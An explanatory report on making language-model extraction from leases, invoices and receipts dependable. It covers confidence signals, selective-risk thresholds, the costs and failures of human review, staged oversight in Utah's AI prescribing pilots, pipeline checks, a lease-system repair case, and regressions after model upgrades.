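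Checking a benchmark carefully can eliminate many of its questions. Kelly and colleagues began their audit with 251 sets of questions. At least three of four people had answered each set correctly in its original form. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 sets because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unreliable grading or variants that had changed the task.

A company that builds a test set from its own leases should expect similar faults. When the system and the reference answer disagree, someone should check the lease before counting the disagreement as the system's error. They should also check a sample of the values on which the two agree, because the annotator and the system may have made the same mistake.

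## Can a system tell which values need human review?

Software can often pick out the values that need checking, but it needs more evidence than the model's stated confidence. Studies from 2026 show that combining signals separates correct values from wrong ones fairly well. It is harder to guarantee that errors among the unchecked values will stay below a chosen limit. Human review also depends on reviewers noticing the mistakes that reach them.

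### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a system extracts 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The company picks a threshold, accepts every value that scores at least that much, and has a person check the rest. Coverage is the share of values it accepts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, defines both for a score c and a threshold t. If every error counts equally, the definitions are:

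Coverage(t) = P(c ≥ t)

Selective risk(t) = P(value is wrong | c ≥ t)

If a system extracts 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, and accepts the 800 whose scores reach the threshold, 8 of the accepted values might be wrong. Coverage, the share of values accepted, is then 80%, and selective risk, the error rate among accepted values, is 1%. The other 42 errors are among the 200 values sent for review, so about one in five of those is wrong. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, about 40 errors would be accepted and only about 10 would reach the reviewer.

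Researchers often evaluate a confidence score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores get about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every correct value scored 0.31 and every wrong one 0.30, the AUROC would be 1, but the scores would be misleading as probabilities. A score is calibrated if about 90% of the values that score 0.9 are correct, and likewise at other levels.

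### Signals from the model itself

Token probability is the easiest signal to get when the provider makes it available. If the model gave "150" a probability of only 0.6 when it wrote annual_rent, someone should probably check the rent. But the probability measures how predictable the text was, not whether the value is right. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a scanned page into text, may misread a 5 as an 8, and a model that copies the 8 can assign it a probability near 1. Constrained decoding can also inflate the probability, as it did for USD in the lease that stated no currency.

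A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence in each value, usually as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to bunch near the top. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the time a page was printed as the document's issue date and stated 94% confidence.

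Some models' confidence scores are more informative than others'. On shop receipts, *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.610 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of that gap arose because the two models filled in different fields. On matched fields, the figures were 0.691 and 0.621.

The third signal is agreement across repeated runs. If a model reads a smudged digit as 3 in three runs and as 8 in two, the disagreement is a useful warning. But if it gives the monthly rent as the annual rent in all five runs, the wrong value gets the highest possible score. Jin and colleagues found that many extraction errors were of this kind, and that agreement across five runs predicted correctness no better than a single confidence figure stated by the model. Five runs also allow only a few different scores, which makes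 it hard to set a precise threshold.

### Comparing the value with other evidence

A second reading helps more if it is likely to fail in a different way from the first. In *Beyond Logprobs*, a study from the financial software company Perfios, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o read each invoice under two prompts. One asked for the value of every field, which tends to make the model give an answer even when the field is absent. The other asked for a list of the values in the document, which tends to make it miss inconspicuous ones. If the first reading of a lease gave a deposit of $12,500, for example, and the second listed no deposit, a person should check the lease.

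Jin and colleagues used a second model from another developer. When the models disagreed, the software kept the value with the higher combined score. Agreement doesn't prove that a value is correct, because an unusual layout can mislead both models. Gurram also warns that simply merging several extractors' output can carry over the dominant model's hallucinations.

Grounding looks for each extracted value in the document itself. In Gurram's tests, values that the software could locate on the receipt were correct 35 percentage points more often than those it could not. A short value such as "2" may appear in eight places, so Gurram divides the strength of a match by the number of equally good matches. Grounding cannot confirm calculated values or detect that a real value was copied into the wrong field, and current systems often fail to mark the exact words. Jin and colleagues partly address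 the wrong-field problem by checking whether a value is where that field usually appears in documents with a similar layout.

In both studies, a small trained classifier combined these signals with measures of image quality and OCR agreement. The table shows how well each approach ranked correct values above wrong ones. Kumar tested 267 fields from real invoices. The ranges for Jin and colleagues cover real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising orders.

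| Signal | AUROC, Kumar | AUROC, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | Not tested |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.550–0.736 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 | 0.544–0.728 |
| Combined signals, one reading | 0.911 | 0.908–0.996 |
| Combined signals, second reading added | 0.928 | 0.915–0.997 |

Part of the improvement comes from training rather than from the extra signals. The first three rows each use a single number without training, whereas the classifiers learned from values that the researchers had marked right or wrong. Kumar's classifier trained only on token probabilities, using fourteen statistics from the two readings, had an AUROC of 0.880, and the one that used only OCR signals reached 0.896. That difference of 0.016 on 267 fields is too small to support Kumar's conclusion that documents, not models, cause extraction errors.

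### How large is the 99.1% band?

GPT-4o got about 26% of Kumar's invoice fields wrong. Kumar's figures for the values with the highest combined scores, 99.1% accuracy and 80% coverage, cannot both be right. Coverage of 80% means accepting 214 of the 267 test values, but only about 196 were correct, so accuracy could be at most 92%. At 99.1% accuracy, coverage could be at most 74%.

The true size is probably smaller still. If the 99.1% is a simple proportion of the test values, it must come from one error among 106 to 117 values, which would be a coverage of 40% to 44%. One error in about 110 is also compatible with a true error rate of around 4%. The result is still useful, since a company that could safely skip two fifths of its checks would save a lot of work, but it is much weaker than 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage.

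### Setting a threshold for a chosen error budget

A company would usually start from the error rate it can tolerate and look for the threshold that delivers it. It can do this with a calibration set, a sample of documents for which it knows the right answers. A simple rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which

(1 + errors among accepted values) / (1 + accepted values) ≤ error budget

With an error budget of 10% and 100 accepted values, the rule permits nine errors, because (9 + 1)/(100 + 1) is 9.9%. But a count as low as nine could be due to luck, and the next 100 accepted values might contain thirteen errors.

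Jin and colleagues use a stricter method called Learn-Then-Test. For each threshold, it calculates how likely a calibration result at least as good as the observed one would be if the true error rate were exactly at the allowed limit. With a true rate of 10%, the chance of five or fewer errors in 100 independent values is about 6%, and the chance of six or fewer is about 12%. A company that wanted 90% confidence could therefore allow at most five errors, and fewer if it tested several thresholds, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

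The table shows the share of fields that Jin and colleagues' full system accepted under three error budgets. The last column shows the share accepted using stated confidence alone.

| Documents | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget | Stated confidence only, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% | 0.1–1.6% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% | 0.1–7.0% |
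| Advertising orders | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% | 0.1–2.9% |

The extractors themselves got only 52% to 64% of fields right, so accepting half to three quarters of the fields without review at a 10% error rate is a considerable achievement. That rate would still be far too high for a bank's payments. With a 5% error limit, people would have to check nearly three quarters of the fields on real invoices.

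The method works best on familiar documents. When a new supplier's invoice is unlike any in the archive, the layout signals add little, and the system should send more of the invoice's fields to review. The guarantee also assumes that future documents resemble the calibration set. Lonkar notes that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent evidence, so a calibration set dominated by a few large suppliers would make the threshold look safer than it is.

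### Why guarantees fail on real receipts

Gurram tested such guarantees on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Automatic scoring marked 49.0% of the fields correct. This is weak evidence of how well the model reads receipts, because the model received only OCR text, not the images. The low accuracy makes the data a demanding test for a confidence score.

Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time using one half for calibration and the other for testing, with an error budget of 10%. The table lists the methods from weakest to strongest guarantee. All but the first use the same simple confidence score.

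| What the method promises | Coverage | Average selective risk | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% errors on average, using a stronger score | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| At most 10% errors on average | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| At most 10% with 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| The same, corrected for related errors | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| At most 10% per document on average with 90% confidence, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

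The practical method, shown in the first row, kept the average error rate below 10%, as intended. But a company normally calibrates once, and the method exceeded that limit in 19 of the 40 splits. The strictest method accepted nothing in 19 splits, and its coverage fell to 0.6% when Gurram also used separate receipts to train the score and set the threshold, as a fully rigorous version requires.

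The simple rule fails partly because errors cluster within documents, so 17 fields from one receipt give the company less information than 17 fields from different receipts. Gurram estimates that this clustering roughly halved the effective size of the calibration set. The clustering barely changed the average error rate but made the rate vary more between splits, which is why a threshold that works on average so often fails.

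Another failure occurs when a company trains a confidence score and sets its threshold on the same receipts. The score has already adapted to the peculiarities of those receipts, so it looks better than it is. On an earlier set of 6,901 fields, this method accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the allowed limit in 95% of splits. When Gurram trained the score on some receipts and set the threshold on others, coverage fell to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%. The problem is worse for more flexible scores; a logistic regression with only five signals was barely affected.

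A score with too few distinct values can also leave no usable threshold. In one run, a step that compared each value with its source text failed without stopping the program and recorded zero for every field. The combined score then had 257 distinct values instead of 1,702, and hundreds of fields tied for the top scores. Because a threshold must accept or reject all tied fields together, the smallest group it could accept had 245 fields. That group's error rate was 11.4%, and no threshold met the error budget. A company with this fault would see its review queue grow suddenly, with no obvious cause.

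The accepted fields may have been more accurate than these figures suggest. Three people independently rechecked 149 of them and found two errors, or 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 4.8%). Gurram attributes the difference to mistakes in the automatic scoring. Of the fields it marked wrong, 21% were actually right, and it marked no wrong fields as right. Correcting for that alone would only lower an error rate of 9.7% to about 7.7%. Either the mistaken labels were especially common among the accepted fields, or the sample was unusual in some other way.

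The practical method also stayed within the budget on average with two other models, but its coverage was much lower, at 16.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.9% for the open model Qwen2.5-14B. On scanned forms, where Sonnet 5 got 67.6% of fields right, the method accepted 49.1%. A company can't carry over a threshold, or even an expected saving, from one model or document type to another.

### When is a check worth its cost?

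An error budget should depend on what errors cost. Let p be the probability that a value is correct, L the cost of an error and k the cost of a check. Accepting the value has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. If reviewers catch every error, checking it costs k. The company should therefore review a value when

(1 − p) × L > k, or equivalently p < 1 − k/L

If an error costs $40 and a check costs $0.50, k/L is 1.25%, and the company should review any value with less than 98.75% confidence. If an error costs $2, as a misspelt street name might, the threshold falls to 75%, so fields in the same lease can need very different thresholds.

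The research targets look loose by comparison. At a 10% error rate and $40 an error, mistakes cost an average of $4 per accepted value, eight times the price of a check. At Gurram's human-checked rate of 1.3%, they would cost $0.52, about the break-even point.

The rule also requires calibrated scores. In Kumar's main test, confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points, even though the ranking was good. Adjusting the scores using separate data cut the gap to 3.4 points, but that is still wide for a decision that depends on whether the chance of an error is above 1.25%.

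It takes a large sample to establish such a low error rate. Lonkar gives the standard formula for a sample with no errors. After n independent error-free values, the upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence is

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A company would need 239 error-free values to show that the error rate is below 1.25%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. If clustering halves the information in the sample, the company would need about twice as many.

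### Reviewers make mistakes too

The 98.75% threshold assumes perfect reviewers. Lonkar replaces that assumption with r, the probability that a value is still wrong after review. The company should then review when

p < 1 − r − k/L

People who extract data from medical records get about 6.6% of fields wrong, according to Garza and colleagues' pooled figure. If reviewers did no better, the threshold would fall from 98.75% to about 92.2%. Above that level, a review would cost more than it saved, partly because the reviewer might replace a correct value with a wrong one.

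Lonkar's formula suits a reviewer who reads the document afresh. Many reviewers instead see the machine's value and only approve or correct it, so the main danger is that they approve an error. Suppose 10,000 values each have a 97% chance of being correct. Accepting them all without review would produce about 300 errors, which cost $12,000. Reviewing them all costs $5,000, plus another $6,000 if reviewers miss half the errors. If they miss more than about 58%, review costs more than it saves.

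Human reviewers will probably miss some errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on people who supervise automated systems. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree if they see the suggestion before forming their own view. People who must approve many requests in a row may stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Skills also fade with disuse, so a reviewer who rarely reads a whole lease may become worse at spotting an amendment that changes the rent.

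Their paper is a position piece mainly about AI agents, and it gives no miss rate that a company could put into the formula. Some of its evidence applies directly to extraction, though. Users have taken the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so a highlighted clause next to an extracted rent could reassure a reviewer who never reads the clause.

A company can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by adding values it knows to be wrong to the review queue. Lonkar recommends also counting the correct values that reviewers change. The company could test for anchoring by hiding the machine's value for some fields and comparing the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them between tasks and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. A better confidence score may also help by sending fewer correct values to review, because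 reviewers have more reason to stay alert when one value in five is wrong than when one in a hundred is.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Human review is expensive, so two systems with the same accuracy can have quite different running costs if one needs more review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a September study from the AI data company Scale AI, tested this with 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to set a confidence threshold for each agent and the other half to test it.

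They calculated the reliability R of the agent and reviewers together as

R = C × a + (1 − C) × h

Here C is coverage, a is the accuracy of the accepted verdicts and h is the accuracy of the reviewed ones. The researchers assumed h was 90% without measuring it. The target for R was 76%, with 95% confidence.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review | Lowest reviewer accuracy that meets the target |
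|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review than Sonnet 5, although it was marginally more accurate without review. Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The Sonnet system would also still meet the target if reviewers were right only 75% of the time, while the GPT-5.4 system would not.

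Both systems exceeded the target, partly because the researchers added a safety margin and partly because the agents used few distinct confidence levels, which limited the choice of thresholds. This limited choice can distort comparisons between agents. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same unaided accuracy in the first half of the cases, and Qwen had the better confidence signal. Yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold produced much higher reliability than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and had to send every case to review.

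Because reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time, and cases accepted without review were right less often, no threshold could raise overall reliability above 90%. To reach 85%, every agent needed human review in more than 90% of cases. These were difficult medical judgements, and copying a rent figure should need less checking, but reviewers' accuracy limits the reliability of any process in which people make the final check.

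### Reducing review in stages

A company with a new system may have too little data to set a reliable threshold. It can check everything at first and reduce the checking as results accumulate. Utah is using this approach in a pilot it approved in October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

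Lonkar's formula estimates how high the true error rate could be after each stage. If the physician found no errors in the first 100 cases, the rate could still be as high as 3.0%. After 500 cases without errors, it could be as high as 0.6%. These limits assume that the cases are independent and that the physician catches every error. They would also apply only to the kinds of patients and treatments in the sample, which is a good reason to begin with a narrow task. This task is narrow because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

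Utah used similar stages in an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the programme would sample about 10% at random. Each class needs its own count because good results with one kind of drug may not carry over to another. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

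The acne pilot has legal safeguards as well as medical ones. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla Health cannot disclaim liability for physical harm from the AI's output, so it still has a financial reason to find errors after the physician's role shrinks. The agreement with the company lasts twelve months and includes a statement that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

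The pilot is too new to show whether these stages work. A 10% sample would miss nine out of ten errors, so it is mainly useful for estimating the error rate and detecting changes in it. But a random sample can catch errors the system made with high confidence, which a confidence threshold would never send to a person, so a company that accepts high-scoring lease values without review also needs one.

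## What engineering makes an extraction system dependable in production?

Human review is the most expensive way to catch an extraction error, so a dependable system catches as many errors as it can in cheaper steps first. Suppose a property company receives one scanned PDF that contains the example lease, a later amendment, and a service-charge schedule with 180 rows and a total. The table shows how a sound pipeline processes that file.

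| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the pages | Blank, rotated or unreadable pages | A misread digit that still looks like a number |
| Identify each document's type | Duplicates, and documents that need a different schema | A document that resembles the wrong type |
| Split long lists | Lists that the model would have cut short | A note elsewhere that changes the meaning of the rows |
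| Extract the fields | Values in wording or layouts that would defeat fixed rules | Its own omissions, hallucinations and wrong values |
| Enforce the schema | Wrong types, missing fields and unlisted labels | A wrong value of the right type |
| Check values in ordinary code | Totals that don't add up, impossible dates, unknown parties | A wrong value that is consistent with everything else |
| Retry with the error stated | Mistakes the model can fix once it knows about them | Errors that no check noticed |
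| Send doubtful values to people | Values with weak evidence behind them | Confident errors, and errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Log every change | Errors that recur, once someone looks for a pattern | Errors that nobody ever corrects |

### Reading and splitting the file

Every later step depends on the text extracted from the page. *GUIDE* (2026) reports that its document system for large companies successfully processed 96% of 120 documents. The system covered 99.2% of pages but recovered only 88.3% of tables. The failures came from timeouts on documents with many images and from poorly structured tables. A pipeline should therefore record which pages it failed to read. Otherwise, a lease whose deposit clause is on an unread page will appear to have no deposit clause.

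The example file contains three documents, and each needs its own schema. The list of document types should include "other", so that an unexpected letter isn't processed with the lease schema. This is also a good point to look for duplicates. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies exact copies. A fresh scan of the same lease has a different checksum, so the software also has to compare the parties and dates with those already on file.

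Models tend to cut long lists short, so the software could send the schedule's 180 rows in six batches of 30, repeat the column headings in each batch, join the results and compare the number of records with the number of rows on the page. A footnote that changes the charges has to go with every batch. The lease and its amendment, however, should go to the model together, since the amendment may replace the rent stated in the lease.

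### Checks in ordinary code

Once the model has filled in the schema, ordinary code can test the values against each other and against the company's records. For a schedule with rows r₁ to rₙ and a printed total T, the test is

|r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ − T| ≤ tolerance

If the landlord rounded each of the 180 charges to the nearest cent, rounding alone could produce a gap of up to 90 cents. A larger gap suggests a missing row or a misread amount. The test does not detect two errors that cancel out or charges that the model has swapped between tenants.

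Equally simple checks test whether the end date equals the start date plus the term, and whether the annual rent is twelve times the monthly rent under the company's definition. On an invoice, the supplier should be on the approved list and the bank account should match the one on file. International bank account numbers contain two check digits calculated from the rest of the number, so code can detect any single digit misread as another.

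Code can also check whether the document supports a value. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) have the model copy a quotation from the document with each value. Their software accepts the value only if the quotation appears word for word in the document and that type of document can state that kind of fact. A plausible but wrong value can still pass. The rule also has to suit the model, because with a small model of 8 billion parameters it rejected correct values and lowered accuracy from 60% to 45%.

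Such checks can intervene often. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that extracts physics results from papers. Its automatic checks rejected or demoted candidate values on 50 of 329 papers. For 20 papers in the production benchmark, the system had no approved way to convert their conventions, so it flagged them for human review instead of guessing.

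Some work, such as compiling exhaustive lists, is better left entirely to code. Handschuh and colleagues asked questions about a portfolio of 100 agreements. A model working alone at a low reasoning setting handled single decisions well but got none of six exhaustive lists exactly right. A hybrid, in which the model only read the documents and rule-based code compiled the lists, answered all ten test questions correctly. Reading the whole portfolio once cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid would become cheaper after about 36 questions.

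### Retrying with the error stated

When a check fails, the software can send the model an error message and ask it to try again. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that does this when extracting solar-cell data from research papers. It allows up to three retries and includes the earlier errors in each retry.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested this method on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. The prompt contained the schema, nothing constrained the output, and each step allowed three retries. Of 973 runs, 948 finished with valid output at every step. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the other 25.

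Haiku's failures show how an error message can mislead by reporting only one of two problems. All 475 of its first replies had the markers that chat models put around code, and the parser reported only that the JSON was invalid. Haiku soon dropped the markers. But in the 24 runs that failed, one field had been too long from the start, and the error messages didn't mention the length limit until Haiku had only one or two retries left. Across all nine models, 354 of 1,101 retry messages reported a parsing error when the underlying data also broke the schema. Verma suggests removing the markers first and then reporting any remaining errors, but has not tested whether this reduces failures.

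The wording of the error message matters too. Handschuh and colleagues tested how well models repaired faulty rules they had drafted. The message "expected ';'" led to a successful repair at the first request in 5 of 10 runs, while a message that named the fix did so in all 10. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) builds such messages from the location of the error, the value observed there and the permitted alternatives. For the lease, the message might be "payment_frequency is 'per month'; use monthly, quarterly, annual or other".

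Retries are riskier when the value itself is in doubt. If the model is told that the 180 charges fall $400 short of the total, it might find the missing row, or it might change a charge to make the sum match. Either correction would pass the check. Verma measured only whether output fitted the schema, so his results don't show how often models alter values this way. A cautious system would compare the replies from before and after the retry, look for each changed value in the document, and send the schedule to a person if any of them can't be found.

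### A lease system that nobody had tested

One property-data company left out most of these steps and later had to repair its system. It had employed 30 temporary workers for three months a year to type up leases, maintenance contracts and short-term rental agreements. A system of more than 80 prompts replaced them and took in 21,000 PDFs between June 2025 and March 2026. When the chief executive called in a consultant in autumn 2025, the system had no tests, no record of corrections and no definition of acceptable accuracy. The consultant later published an account of the repairs but obscured some internal metrics for confidentiality, so the figures are better evidence of the pattern than of exact rates.

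The consultant first counted how many documents the staff discarded after processing. Rent rolls list the tenants and rents in a building, sometimes across hundreds of rows.

| Document type | Discarded, June–September 2025 | Discarded, October 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent rolls | 41 of 52 (79%) | 199 of 250 (80%) |
| Short-term agreements | 2,374 of 7,112 (33%) | 1,861 of 3,393 (55%) |
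| Leases | 432 of 1,737 (25%) | 1,524 of 6,542 (23%) |
| Maintenance contracts | None reported | 373 of 1,489 (25%) |

Rent rolls had by far the worst rate but made up less than 4% of the discarded documents. Most discards were short-term agreements. Many discards had nothing to do with misreading. In October and January alone, staff discarded more than 3,000 documents with notes such as "duplicate" or "already in system", about three quarters of all discards in the second period. A check for duplicates at the start would have avoided much of this waste.

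Among the documents that staff kept, they later corrected about 12% of financial values. The consultant broke down 300 corrections to the base rent:

| Correction | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero to a positive amount | 127 | The system failed to find a rent that existed |
| Positive amount to a smaller one | 127 | It picked the wrong figure, or the company already had a newer rent |
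| Positive amount to a larger one | 33 | It gave a monthly rent as annual, or missed a later increase |
| Positive amount to zero | 9 | It gave a rent that should not exist |
| Format only | 4 | The number was already right |

Omissions were therefore far more common than clear hallucinations. The second row is ambiguous because some corrections may reflect newer information rather than a misread lease. For example, a lease might state a rent of $150,000 that the parties later renegotiated to $132,000. If that explained the whole row, at most 169 of the 300 corrections would be extraction errors. Recording "not found" as zero instead of null made the problem worse.

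The prompts also asked the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Staff corrected high-scoring and low-scoring values at similar rates, so the consultant removed the score. A second prompt asked the model to compare each finished record with its document, which produced a useful comment about two times in ten. Staff ignored the comments, and the consultant removed this prompt too.

Three rule-based warnings replaced it. The software warned staff if a lease was worth less than the previous tenant's, if its value had risen by more than 10% since the last term at the same property, or if a new class of property differed from the regional average by more than 20%. Staff could override a warning, but the system recorded each override. According to the consultant, these rules caught most of the errors that mattered, though no figures support this.

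Another repair made the prompts easier to change. Eleven lease fields had shared a single prompt, which ran on the older model GPT-4.1. It contained about 80 lines of shared instructions and a few lines specific to each field, so an edit meant to improve extraction of base rent could make extraction of the other ten fields worse. The team gave each field its own prompt and also split up the prompt with the highest correction rate, which extracted six fields at once. Separate prompts require more calls to the model, but the team can now test a change to one field separately.

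The company stopped using a language model to read rent rolls. For a building with 200 units, the model had returned made-up rows or only a handful of the real ones. The company now uses ordinary pattern-matching code to read these lists, which differ in details such as currency signs but are otherwise regular.

The last repair was to add an audit trail. Previously, a correction erased the model's original value, and the review screen made it easy to replace a correct rent already on file with a wrong one from the model. The system now stores each record before and after every edit and asks for the reason, so that the company can eventually tell which edits fixed extraction errors and which added newer information.

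Nobody measured accuracy before the repairs, so nobody can say how much they improved it. The new tests also miss scanning errors, because they treat the text from the scanning software as correct. If that software drops a zero from the rent and the model copies the result, the test counts the answer as right.

### Valid JSON that broke its contract

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned an industrial shift log into a summary for the incoming crew and a compliance dashboard. One prompt contained the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which required certain sections to exist and have content. Lists of events or pending tasks were missing or empty.

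The team went through the output fields one at a time and asked whether each value already existed in the log. More than half did, including timestamps, severity levels and descriptions. The new system handles the two kinds of field separately, in four passes:

1. Ordinary code copies every value that already exists in the log.
2. The model makes only the judgements that need interpretation, such as which section an entry belongs in. It labels each answer with the entry's ID.
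3. Code combines the two. If the model has also returned a copied field and its version differs, the code keeps the original and logs the difference.
4. The model links each conclusion to the log entries that support it.

The share of summaries that met the contract rose from 0% to 47%. The team then compared the failed summaries with their inputs and found that in every case the operator had logged no system conditions. An empty section could mean that nothing had happened or that the software had failed. After the team made the code state explicitly when there was nothing to report, the share rose to 73% and then 100%.

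More than half of the improvement therefore came from properly recording when information was missing, the same problem as the lease system's zeros. The test set was 15 synthetic logs, so 47% means seven logs. Meeting the contract shows only that the sections had content, so the model's judgements could still be wrong. Microsoft describes the fourth pass as the least validated. The result held when the team switched to another model, as expected, because ordinary code now builds the structure.

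### What teams with working systems do

A broader study suggests that many teams accept similar restrictions. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed AI agents between April and November 2025. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a fixed workflow instead of letting the model plan its own. For example, one health-insurance agent always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

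Testing was less systematic. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams (75%) had no formal benchmark and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between live versions. In the survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered the question on testing used human evaluation, though even with a random sample the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The paper's abstract says these teams depend "primarily" on people, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used a model as a judge.

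Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks, Berkeley events and an online course rather than at random, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The study shows that teams with live users often chose control over autonomy, at least with the models of 2025. It can't show that short workflows made these systems succeed, because it covered only systems that had reached production or a pilot and had no comparison group of failed projects.

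Some teams also found that switching to a newer model could break a working system, because their prompts and tests depended on how the old model behaved. One team therefore ran the old and new models side by side.

### When the model changes

A company that uses a hosted model can't avoid upgrades for long. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, forced migrations happen roughly every 12 months and affect every product built on the retired model.

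Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 3,933 code changes linked to retired models in open-source projects. An estimated 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median delay across all the changes was 39 days. The 82% figure overstates how many applications broke, because 45% of the late migrations in a hand-checked sample were planned changes with no sign of a failure. Another 40% were repairs to live systems. The model's name was in the source code in 94% of cases, and only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test.

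In the most worrying failures, about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had turned the provider's error into what looked like a normal result. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever. A lease system with the same flaw might return null for every deposit, as if none of the leases had a deposit clause.

Even a better model can do harm. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 values right and the new one gets 970. The new model might have fixed 40 errors and introduced 20. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each new error a negative flip and define the rate as

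negative flip rate = P(new answer is wrong | old answer was right)

Here it is 20/950, or 2.1%. If those 20 values are in a field the company accepts without review, more errors will reach its database even though average accuracy has risen.

Sheng and Lu tested updates to small open models. On one set of programming problems, each updated model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old model had solved. They tested signals for predicting these failures, such as low confidence or a large change in token probabilities, but no signal worked best for every task and update. The failure rates may not apply to extraction with a strong model, but a company can't assume it will know which outputs to check after an update.

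The prompt affects how many regressions a model update causes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found much higher regression rates with one prompt than with another for nearly all the model families tested. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude versions, found more change on JSON tasks than on database or login code. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, which could break software that expects the record alone.

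*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating a change of model as a software release and retesting every step that calls the model. For the example lease, that includes identifying the document type as well as extracting the rent. The company can run the old and new models on the same documents for a while, compare their outputs field by field, and have someone check any disagreements against the lease.

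### Test sets and monitoring

Retesting requires a set of documents with known answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. Prompt edits need testing as much as new models do. When Commey added general-purpose rules to a prompt, the small model Qwen 2.5 passed only 9 of 30 tests on questions about supplied documents, down from 26. More explicit instructions about the output format did improve extraction, though.

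A set of this size finds common faults but can miss rare ones. If a change breaks 1% of documents, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Choosing difficult documents helps. The lease consultant's guide, *how to build evals for llm prompts in production*, recommends including known failures from production, which are recorded in the audit trail, and treating the several years of one lease as a single case.

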